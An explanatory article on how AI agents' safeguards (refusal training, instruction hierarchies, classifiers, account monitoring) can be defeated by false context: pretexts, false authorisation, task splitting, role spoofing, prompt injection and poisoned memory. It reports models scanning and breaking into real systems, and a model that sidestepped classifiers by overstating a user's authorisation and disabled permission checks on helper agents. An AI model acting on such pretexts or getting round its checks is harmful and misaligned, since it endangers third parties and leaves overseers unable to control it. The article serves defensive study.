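# Safety controls for AI agents and how false context defeats them

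## What is an agent's operational context, and why does its safety depend on it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on other systems with little human direction. Programmers use agents to fix code in their repositories, and companies connect them to mailboxes, customer records and web browsers. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, observes that when an ordinary chatbot goes wrong, the damage is mostly limited to the text it produces unless a person acts on it. An agent can delete files or send messages itself.

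Developers and companies therefore equip agents with safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model that are meant to stop an agent from doing harm. Many safeguards have to judge whether an action is acceptable, and that often depends on facts outside the computer, such as who wants it done, why, and with whose permission. An agent usually cannot check these facts directly, so it relies on its operational context, which is everything it receives about its task, including instructions, identities, permissions, tool results, stored notes and claims about its surroundings. If this context is false, a safeguard can work as designed and still allow a harmful action.

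### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on a programmer's own machine. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some details about the machine and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The harness, not the model, carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

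Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so the model rereads a false sentence added at the third step at every later step. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. That version may well keep a false claim but omit who made it.

Errors also spread through the world outside the prompt. Baek and colleagues describe how this happens. A misleading input alters the model's reasoning, and the resulting decision changes a stored note or triggers a tool that changes an outside system. When the agent later observes the changed system, the original falsehood looks like an ordinary fact about the environment, and the agent plans accordingly.

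### Who writes the context

Some of the people who write to an agent's context are its principals, the parties whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. An operator is the company or person that sets an agent up for a purpose and writes its standing instructions. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop is both operator and user. Developers train models to rank their principals, but much of an agent's context comes from people who are not principals.

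| Part of the context | What it holds | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Purpose, rules, limits, permissions | The developer and the operator |
| User messages | The task, and the user's account of who is asking and why | The user, anyone using the user's account, and the author of any text the user pastes in |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool does and how to call it | The developer, the operator, the user, and whoever runs an outside tool service |
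| Tool results | Command output, file contents, database records | Whoever controls the data or system behind the tool |
| Web pages, documents and email | Material the agent reads during the task | Anyone who can publish a page, share a file or send a message |
| Memory | Notes and records from earlier tasks | The agent, drawing on anything it has read |
| Skill and configuration files | Instructions for a kind of task or a particular project | The user, the operator, and anyone who can alter the files |
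| Details of the surroundings | Working folder, network access, whether the setting is a test | The harness and the operator |
| Messages from other agents | Requests, findings, reports of finished work | The other agents and, through them, everyone who writes to their context |

The table's rows overlap in practice. Codex can take tools from outside services, and Bolin notes that those services can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Project files named AGENTS.md come before the user's message in the prompt, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, so someone with permission to edit the project can also change what the agent reads before the request. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent usually keeps its long-term memory in an external store and retrieves entries from it later, so an attacker can plant an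 entry that takes effect long afterward.

Part of the Codex prompt describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent's commands run. It covers which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has, and when it must ask the user first. The sandbox limits what a command can do whether or not the model accounts for it, while the description only informs the model's choices. If the two disagree, the model plans its actions around the wrong limits.

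### One scan, two meanings

Suppose a user asks an agent to find every machine that responds within a range of addresses on a company's network, list the software on each, and test whether an intruder could exploit any known weakness in it. Companies pay specialists for this service so they can learn about weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. But the same work is an attack, and a crime, if the network's owner did not order it.

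In both cases, the agent would use the same tools on the same addresses and get the same replies. The cases differ in whether the owner and the tester have an agreement, which the agent can't check on the network. At most, its context contains a statement about the agreement, such as a line in the operator's instructions, a sentence from the user or a copy of a contract, which is also just text that anyone can type.

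In practice, a rule such as "scan only with the owner's consent" becomes "scan only when the context contains a statement that the owner consents". Anyone who can supply that statement can satisfy the rule without persuading the model to abandon it. The safeguard needs to establish the delegation (the range of actions that a principal has actually authorised), but it has only a claim about the delegation. How reliable that claim is depends on its provenance, meaning where it came from and whether anyone can check it.

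Refusing all scans would close this gap, but it would also take the tool away from the honest consultant and the company's own security staff. Blocking a legitimate request is called a false refusal, and it does harm when it leaves a weak server undiscovered.

### Who supplies the falsehood, and who pays for it

The user may lie. For example, someone with no connection to the company may claim to work for a security firm that the company has hired. A false account that makes a harmful request look legitimate is called a pretext, and here it harms the owner of the network. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a state-backed group used much the same story on Claude in its 2025 espionage campaign. Because the adversary is one of the agent's principals, an agent that follows its principals faithfully does not prevent the harm.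 The liar may even be the operator, who also writes the standing instructions.

An outsider can also place instructions or false claims in material that someone else's agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. This time the company's own administrator orders the scan, honestly and with full permission, but a document the agent consults contains text from an intruder. The text adds a neighbouring range of addresses to the job or tells the agent to send its findings elsewhere. The harm usually falls on the agent's own user or operator, whose files and permissions the outsider in effect gets to use, but it can also fall on third parties, such as the owner of the neighbouring addresses. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), gives a more everyday example, in which a recruiter's system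 scores CVs and an applicant hides a line in his CV that tells the system to approve him. The recruiter gets a worthless score, and presumably a better applicant loses an interview.

In the remaining case, the operator gives the agent false context by mistake. The operator types the wrong range of addresses, or describes a live network as a test network, and the agent scans machines whose owners never agreed to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened at the company. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the test environment, the machines did have access. One research model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others online and broke into a real company's application before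 it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic concluded that the line between acceptable and harmful conduct depends on how the model understands its situation. That seems right, but the report is a company's account of its own mistake. False context also does not explain everything in it, since an older model kept attacking after its written reasoning had identified the system as real.

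The three situations need different remedies. Checking users' identities does not protect an agent against text in a CV. It would also have let Anthropic's staff through, since they were who they said they were and believed what they wrote. Distrusting outside documents does not help against a user who lies in the opening message.

### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

When an agent takes orders from a CV, the problem is similar to one that programmers have largely solved in conventional software. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into a command, which the database then runs. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the entry as part of the command.

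A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and generates further tokens from it. In Codex, every item in the prompt carries a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model has only learned to apply these weights, and nothing enforces them, so they can fail. David C writes that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, only the next token. Developers try to detect injected text, mark outside material as data, or train models to prioritise genuine instructions, but he argues that each of these defences imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure of the kind that SQL injection has. He bases this conclusion on how the models work, and it leaves room for defences that make attacks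 rarer or less damaging.

He prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about a commercial computing service. The service ran a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

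Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, with no way to keep them apart. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct when it was written. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it could no longer accidentally use the system's authority on the user's behalf.

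An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its user's permissions is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. But the compiler wrote statistics in one place in its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the proper authority to each. A model's decision depends on the whole prompt at once, and nobody can identify which part acted for the user and which part acted for the stranger. This supports David C's phrase "inherently confusable". Engineers can still apply part of Hardy's lesson by limiting which tools and files the agent can access.

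The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people thought of it as something a user did to a chatbot, for example to override or extract the operator's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which someone other than the user writes the text. It demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and purpose-built test applications. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page still influenced the assistant reading the page for them. Greshake and colleagues argued that emails an assistant processes automatically and code in public repositories could carry the same attack. The possible consequences they described included theft of personal data, fraud, and injected text that copies itself into a model's memory or emails itself to new victims. They compared processing untrusted text to running an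 untrusted program. Their individual examples on early 2023 products proved that the attack was possible, which was news at the time, but they don't provide a success rate for today's agents.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and Greshake and colleagues count a user's evasion of content restrictions as prompt injection. Keeping the terms apart makes it easier to see which safeguard has failed. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is ordinarily the user. Early jailbreaks, as Greshake and colleagues describe them, typically set up a hypothetical scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions, or simulated an unrestricted "developer mode".

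Prompt injection gets a model to treat untrusted text as if it came from a principal. The requested action may be innocent in itself. Email assistants are supposed to forward email, for example, so a model that resisted every jailbreak might still forward the user's mail to a stranger because a message in the inbox contained an instruction to do so. An attacker can also combine the two techniques by planting text that contains a jailbreak.

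In the scan example, a user who tells the agent to imagine that it has no rules is attempting a traditional jailbreak. A user who claims that the company hired him leaves the rules in place but gives the agent false facts to apply them to. A line in a document that orders the agent to scan more addresses is an indirect prompt injection. If the line instead claimed that those addresses belong to the company, a filter that looks for commands hidden in data would not catch it, because it contains no command.

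## What safeguards do model developers put on agents?

When someone asks a commercial agent to scan a company's network, several safeguards apply. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests and to rank the parties that give it instructions. Separate programs called classifiers monitor the conversation as it happens and can stop it or pass it to a weaker model. Later, the developer's staff and software may review the user's whole account. These safeguards act at different times and use different information, so a lie that gets past one may fail against another.

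Developers describe their safeguards in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is especially useful because the two are the same model with different protections. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Comparing the two lets the company test what training achieves by itself and what the classifiers add. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

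### Training the model to refuse

After its first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further to make the responses they approve of more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden actions to check, and whether it refuses can depend on how a request is worded.

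Some requests are harmful whoever makes them, but for many others the harm depends on the circumstances. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They should obey operators and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely can. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), contains some absolute prohibitions but mostly relies on the model's judgement of the situation.

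ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives the example of a user who asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude should assume that he wants to avoid an accident, and answer. If he asks for instructions for making the gas, Claude should be more hesitant. The two answers might contain much of the same chemistry. Claude infers the user's purpose from the wording, so someone with a bad purpose can choose the first wording.

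A model can sometimes respond safely without guessing whether the user's stated purpose is real. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Mythos 5.1 to write a scene for a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. This approach only works when the model can separate the dangerous part of a request from the rest, which it can't do with a network scan because the scan itself is the dangerous part.

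Anthropic tested its models' training without the extra safeguards by running 61 malicious and 61 legitimate requests ten times each in Claude Code, its coding agent.

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 83.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| Legitimate requests helped with | 99.7% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.4% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and helped with the most legitimate ones, an expected trade-off. Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 while helping with more legitimate ones, so developers can apparently improve one score without lowering the other.

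The requests that Anthropic classified in advance as legitimate included running network reconnaissance tools and testing websites for vulnerabilities, which are similar to the consultant's scan. Helping with them counted as a success. An impostor could send the same words, and the score doesn't measure how often the model would help him.

Another test in the card, more directly relevant to impostors, used about 4,100 simulated investigations in which one model probed another's conduct and a third scored it. One score measures "accepting unverifiable authorization", which means treating a claim of authority or permission as verified and then doing something the model would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5, which Anthropic found worrying. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the scenarios are not a sample of real use.

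Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise.

Standing instructions prevent some of the harmful responses a model would otherwise give. Across harmful requests in 16 policy areas, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without standing instructions and 99.53% of the time with the ones Anthropic uses in its own chat product. Operators who build agents on the bare model have to write their own, and a dishonest operator can leave them out.

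In all these cases the model has only its operational context and its training to rely on. It may detect a story that contradicts itself or the files on the machine, but it has no way to detect a consistent lie about a contract it can't look up.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

An agent may receive conflicting instructions from its operator, its user and a web page. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", so that instructions from more trusted sources would take priority. The company's first Model Spec, from the same year, ranked the sources of instructions. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the platform's rules came first, followed by the developer (OpenAI's word for the operator), the user and finally the tools. Models were to treat quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions in them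 as information.

The second version kept this order with small changes and had models ignore untrusted data by default, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That review endorses the chain of command for practical purposes but criticises OpenAI's examples as too easy, since several considerations already pointed to the same answer, and calls for cases that show where the line falls. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, which determines what the model should prioritise when they conflict. Under the chain of command, an agent should also fill in details that its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

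Anthropic supplements its constitution with narrower guidelines on matters such as cybersecurity requests and tool integrations. Anthropic says these often contain knowledge that Claude lacks by default and should never conflict with the constitution. The two companies want models to handle instructions in tool results in much the same way. In its September card, Anthropic counts an attack as successful when a model follows an instruction that an outsider has hidden in an email. Claims of authority are harder to handle. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi discusses how Claude should address them, along with jailbreaks and prompt injections.

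Ranking instructions helps against a document that orders the agent to scan additional addresses, but much less against one that falsely says the company owns them, because the model is supposed to treat the document's text as information. Ignoring every document would prevent this, but the agent often needs documents to do its work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 better resisted direct prompt injection in OpenAI's tests. A model can follow unauthorized instructions less often and still treat a false statement as true.

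The ranking also depends on labels that the harness attaches to each piece of text. A label identifies the channel through which the text arrived, not the person who wrote it. Text from someone who stole a user's password therefore gets the user's rank. An operator's false statement gets the operator's higher rank, whether the operator is lying or has mistaken a live network for a test network.

OpenAI's approach is easier to predict, since an operator can work out which instruction should take priority. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any sensible rule itself and to act well in cases the rules don't cover. Such judgement might catch a suspicious order from a high-ranking party. But Claude needs an accurate picture of the situation to judge well, and a good pretext gives it a false one. Absolute prohibitions are safer in this respect because no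 claim about the requester changes the answer. But developers can't extend them to network scanning without also refusing honest consultants.

### Classifiers that read the traffic

If the model accepts a pretext, its training to refuse may fail. Developers therefore add classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller automated AI systems. Fable 5's biology classifiers detect when someone requests a restricted task and when the model produces a harmful output.

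Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes cybersecurity safeguards with two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the results from both determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on forbidden exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

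A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system intervenes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 sessions are attacks. A strict threshold might stop 95 of the attacks and 2% of the legitimate sessions, or about 2,000 false refusals. A looser one might stop 80 attacks and 0.2% of the legitimate sessions, or about 200 false refusals. The strict threshold stops 15 more attacks but causes about 1,800 more false refusals. Under either threshold, most of the blocked sessions are legitimate because attacks are rare.

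Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately strict safeguards, acknowledging that they were tighter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company said they would intervene in "less than 5% of sessions", as reported in Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. That figure includes both correct catches and mistakes, so it isn't a rate of false refusals. Fable 5.1 makes fewer such mistakes than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Opus 5 because Anthropic wanted a wider margin for a more capable model.

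Some published figures don't include these false refusals. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 without standing instructions refused 0% of harmless but sensitive requests. Anthropic ran that test without the production classifiers, so the result reflects the model's training, and a security consultant using the deployed model may still see false refusals.

In the June card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes in a test of building exploits (working attacks on software flaws). The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the agent had often done a fair amount of work by then. 10a Labs, a testing firm, found that the classifiers responded to more than risky keywords and detected the broader operation once enough pieces had appeared together. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could split tasks into smaller chunks and backtrack whenever a safeguard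 blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards. Fable 5 completed only 5%.

Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had more success. They found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and after about two more days they sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious agentic task. They could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably. These were interim results from a short test, so they don't show how long the safeguards would hold against a patient attacker.

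A classifier, like the model, has access to the conversation but can't check the consultant's contract. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by setting limits based on the work itself. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. A classifier can check the form of the code much more easily than the user's employment, but this rule also blocks defenders who have only the compiled program and lets attackers search open-source software.

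Omission is harder to guard against. Trajectory Labs, another testing firm, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten cases, however, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and never revealed the target or the overall objective. No individual request in these cases had to contain a false statement. Four of the ten cases led to a working exploit with the help of a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so an attacker may have gained little in practice.

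Hiding the safeguards from users also affects the threshold. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards because it could then target them more narrowly and cause few false refusals. It later apologised and called this the wrong trade-off, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company decided that users deserve to know about the safeguards, but visible ones are easier to work around, and keeping them robust meant more false refusals until the classifiers improved.

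Anthropic uses separate probes to detect prompt injection in tool results before the model acts on them. The probes flag content that looks like an injected instruction, but a plain false statement doesn't look like one. In Claude Code, a classifier examines the agent's tool calls and blocks potentially dangerous ones. It can stop a destructive command regardless of the text that prompted it, but to judge whether an ordinary scan is permitted, it has to rely on the information in the context.

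### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, the developer can offer something between a full answer and a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggered Fable 5's classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Programmers who connect to the model directly have flagged requests blocked by default and receive a category for the reason, but they can choose to have a weaker model take over. An agent that connects directly may therefore stop mid-task unless its operator has planned for a fallback.

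If flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, a biologist with a harmless question still gets an answer, though a less capable one. The developer can therefore set a stricter threshold. In August, Anthropic described passing biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and defended the overblocking by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Fable 5.1 still passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Because the classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

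How much protection the fallback provides depends on the gap in ability between the two models. In Anthropic's June tests, Mythos 5 without its safeguards produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. When the task was only to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. The fallback therefore removes much of the ability to turn a flaw into an attack, but much less of the ability to trigger a known one. CyberScoop also noted that users limited to Opus 4.8's answers still have impressive dual-use capabilities, meaning ones useful for both attack and defence.

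Anthropic also adjusts safeguards to what a model can do. Sonnet 5 is far less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This seems reasonable as long as the company measures capability accurately.

With a fallback based on the type of work, the hired consultant and the impostor both get the weaker model for the scan, so claiming to have a contract should gain the impostor little. That is an advantage over training alone, where the claim might get the model to help at full strength. But the consultant gets weaker help too, which is why Anthropic also offers vetted customers looser safeguards. If the classifier misses the request, as with a divided task, the fallback doesn't trigger and the strongest model answers.

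### Monitoring accounts over time

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't connect it with earlier ones. In one of Trajectory Labs' cases, Fable 5.1 wrote components of an exploit as separate, harmless-looking tasks in fresh conversations. The developer has to keep the conversations and compare them later to see that such pieces belong together. thezvi reports that Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable 5. Retention reduces privacy and presumably rules out customers who can't let an outside company store their data.

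Reviewers who look at an account's history have information that the model lacked when it acted. A single session may look the same whether the user is a consultant testing a client's network or a thief, but over a month the thief's targets might include dozens of companies with no apparent connection. This evidence is still ambiguous, since a busy security firm also has many clients. Monitoring also happens after the fact, so it may reveal an intrusion only once the agent has copied the data.

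A transcript can also expose false context that the agent produced itself. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A reviewer could identify the overstatements by comparing the agent's statements with the user's actual words. A reviewer can't check a user's lie about a contract this way, because the transcript contains only the user's false claim.

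A developer that finds misuse can ban the account, but the person behind it can open another or switch to another company's model. An attacker can also divide a project between several accounts or companies, so that no company has the whole record. Sharing intelligence can fill some of these gaps. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Those organisations could check their own systems for signs of a break-in, and they knew whether they had hired anyone to test their security.

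## In what ways can context be falsified to get past the safeguards?

Training, instruction ranking, classifiers and account reviews all depend on some part of an agent's operational context, so an attacker can choose which part to falsify. He can lie about who he is, what permission he has, or what setting the agent is working in. He can split up the task to hide its purpose. He can also pass his words off as someone else's, corrupt files that the agent will use again, or move a conversation toward harm so slowly that no single message stands out. Attackers can combine these seven methods, but each corrupts a different judgement, and a safeguard that catches one may miss the others.

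### False identity, authorisation and setting

A requester can claim a false identity or role, as when the thief in the scan example calls himself a security consultant. The claim misleads the model about whether he has a legitimate need, and it defeats training that makes the model more willing to help professionals. One agent can also pose as another. Conventional distributed systems establish identity with cryptographic authentication, but agents often rely on the conversation and on role descriptions, according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

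In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, chat access, lasting memory and a virtual machine each, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and the agents were also vulnerable to people impersonating an owner. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Other attempts at manipulation failed. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that these failures can happen but not how often.

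A false identity does harm only where identity affects what the model or the surrounding software will allow. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a model first acknowledged that it couldn't verify a user's claim to be its developer, then declared the claim verified based on a test it had written and graded itself. But it still refused to give him internal addresses, access keys and other secrets.

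False authorisation is an untrue claim that someone with the authority to permit an action has permitted it. A consultant could give his real name and employer but lie about having the client's consent. The claim misleads the agent about what it has been authorised to do, and it can also defeat a separate monitor that reads the same claim.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested eleven language models as monitors that approve or refuse actions proposed by another agent. The 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, were acceptable only with verified authorisation. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions when a note reported a claim of authorisation and marked it as unverified, but 60% when the note stated that the action was authorised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's approval rate rose from 6% to 98.5%. Some monitors ignored the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the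 actions when nobody claimed authorisation and 99% when someone did, even with the claim marked as unverified. Nine of the eleven were fairly small models that anyone can download, so these rates may not carry over to the strongest current agents.

A false setting is an untrue claim about the circumstances of an action, for example that it is part of an exercise, a competition or a simulation. Security competitions do ask contestants to break into machines built for the purpose. A model given such a claim can correctly recognise an attack and still conclude that it will hurt nobody. The claim defeats training and classifiers that allow legitimate exercises, because a real attack involves the same technical work. Anthropic mistakenly told its models that a live network was a simulation, and this contributed to real break-ins.

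An outsider can also supply false context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that plant false facts, such as an invented weather report, in material the agent consults. The agent then does what its task would require if the report were true.

None of these three lies takes technical skill. The liar only has to know what an honest user would say and type it in the same box. Hu also added unsupported claims of authorisation to harmful prompts from WildGuard, an existing safety benchmark, and average approval across nine models rose from 16% to 30%. Software can find such claims without human help. In tests on the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker settled on claims of institutional authority, such as compliance rules and internal memos. Four variants of the compliance story accounted for 54% of its successful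 direct attacks. Blocking these stories by their wording would cause false refusals, because real compliance officers write much the same sentences.

### Task splitting

Task splitting means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1. The user withholds the context that would reveal their purpose rather than inventing false context.

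*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies this to agents. Its benchmark contains 253 harmful tasks, each divided into three to nine steps (six on average) so that no step contains both the capability and the specific details that make it harmful. In the scan example, the user asks for a general network tool in one step without naming a target, and in another asks the agent to tidy up a list of addresses without mentioning a scan.

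Any check that evaluates requests one at a time must fail when an attacker splits a harmful task into pieces that honest users also request. Suppose three honest users each ask for a different piece, and an attacker asks for all three. His requests can be identical to theirs, so the check must either block the honest users or let the attacker get what he needs.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 50 harmful biology questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them when asked directly, but 48% of the harmless-looking parts they were split into. A standard classifier scored only 0.60 at detecting these parts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks. Giving a larger classifier a record of each user's most suspicious requests raised its score from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers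 could still weaken this defence by mixing in many harmless requests.

A user's history only helps if the service knows which requests come from the same user. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who spreads the pieces of a harmful task across accounts that the service can't connect, then combines the answers on his own machine. The service's records look the same whether one person asked for the pieces or several strangers did. Sun and colleagues proved that even an ideal defender, who knows exactly what each request could contribute to a harmful task, can't tell the two cases apart.

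The ideal defender can still do well in one situation, when honest users who need the same pieces keep returning under recognisable accounts. The service can then be stricter with newcomers while blocking few honest users. If honest users also arrive as newcomers, the strictness blocks them too. If the attacker can retry, he learns from each decision what will pass, and the defender loses the advantage.

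Sun and colleagues then tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each to block no more than 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. An effective defence would need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. The result depends on the attacker having a steady supply of unconnected accounts, which may be harder to get for some services than others.

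### False provenance

False provenance makes an outsider's words appear to come from a principal, as when an agent follows an indirect prompt injection as if its own user had typed it. The agent misjudges whose instruction it is reading, so the ranking of instructions gives the outsider's instruction the user's priority. The outsider doesn't have to justify the action, because the agent is supposed to obey its user.

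Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even though the harness's labels should let them tell the outsider from the user. They built probes that read a model's activations and estimate which speaker the model associates with a passage. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

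Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested text from an outsider that imitates both the style of a user's message and the formatting around it. In ordinary office and household tasks, models carried out the outsider's request more than 95% of the time, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.5%. The researchers also used AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection in which some of the planted requests are plainly malicious. Claude Opus 5 refused most of those malicious requests, but it gave the outsider about as much authority as the user, complying with 28.6% when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from an outsider.

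This test favored the attacker, since Edelman and colleagues let him insert any text, while real tools can filter some of it out. Their results also suggest why training hasn't solved the problem. When they trained a model to ignore imitations of a user's style, it remained vulnerable to imitations of the formatting.

False provenance is easier to check than a lie about a contract, because the harness already has a record of where each piece of text came from. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that uses this record. It flags a mismatch when a probe finds that the model is treating part of a tool result as the user's words, and in their tests it separated clean conversations from attacks almost perfectly. The detector would presumably not help when a user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, a case that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*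 also describes. The user has then given the file's author real authority, perhaps without meaning to.

### Corruption of lasting context

An agent's memory, skill files and tool descriptions carry over from one task to the next, so corrupting them changes what the agent treats as established fact or normal procedure. This defeats classifiers that check the user's current request for an attack, because that request can be entirely honest. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 155 test cases built around this situation.

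*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of planted memory. Two are commands, one of which applies only when a condition is met. Another is text that stands out enough for the agent to keep it when condensing its history. The other three are false facts that fit the agent's policies, false precedents, and extra steps in a skill's procedure. A false precedent might be a note that the owner approved a similar scan last month. An agent that reads the note may never ask for permission, because it appears to have an answer already.

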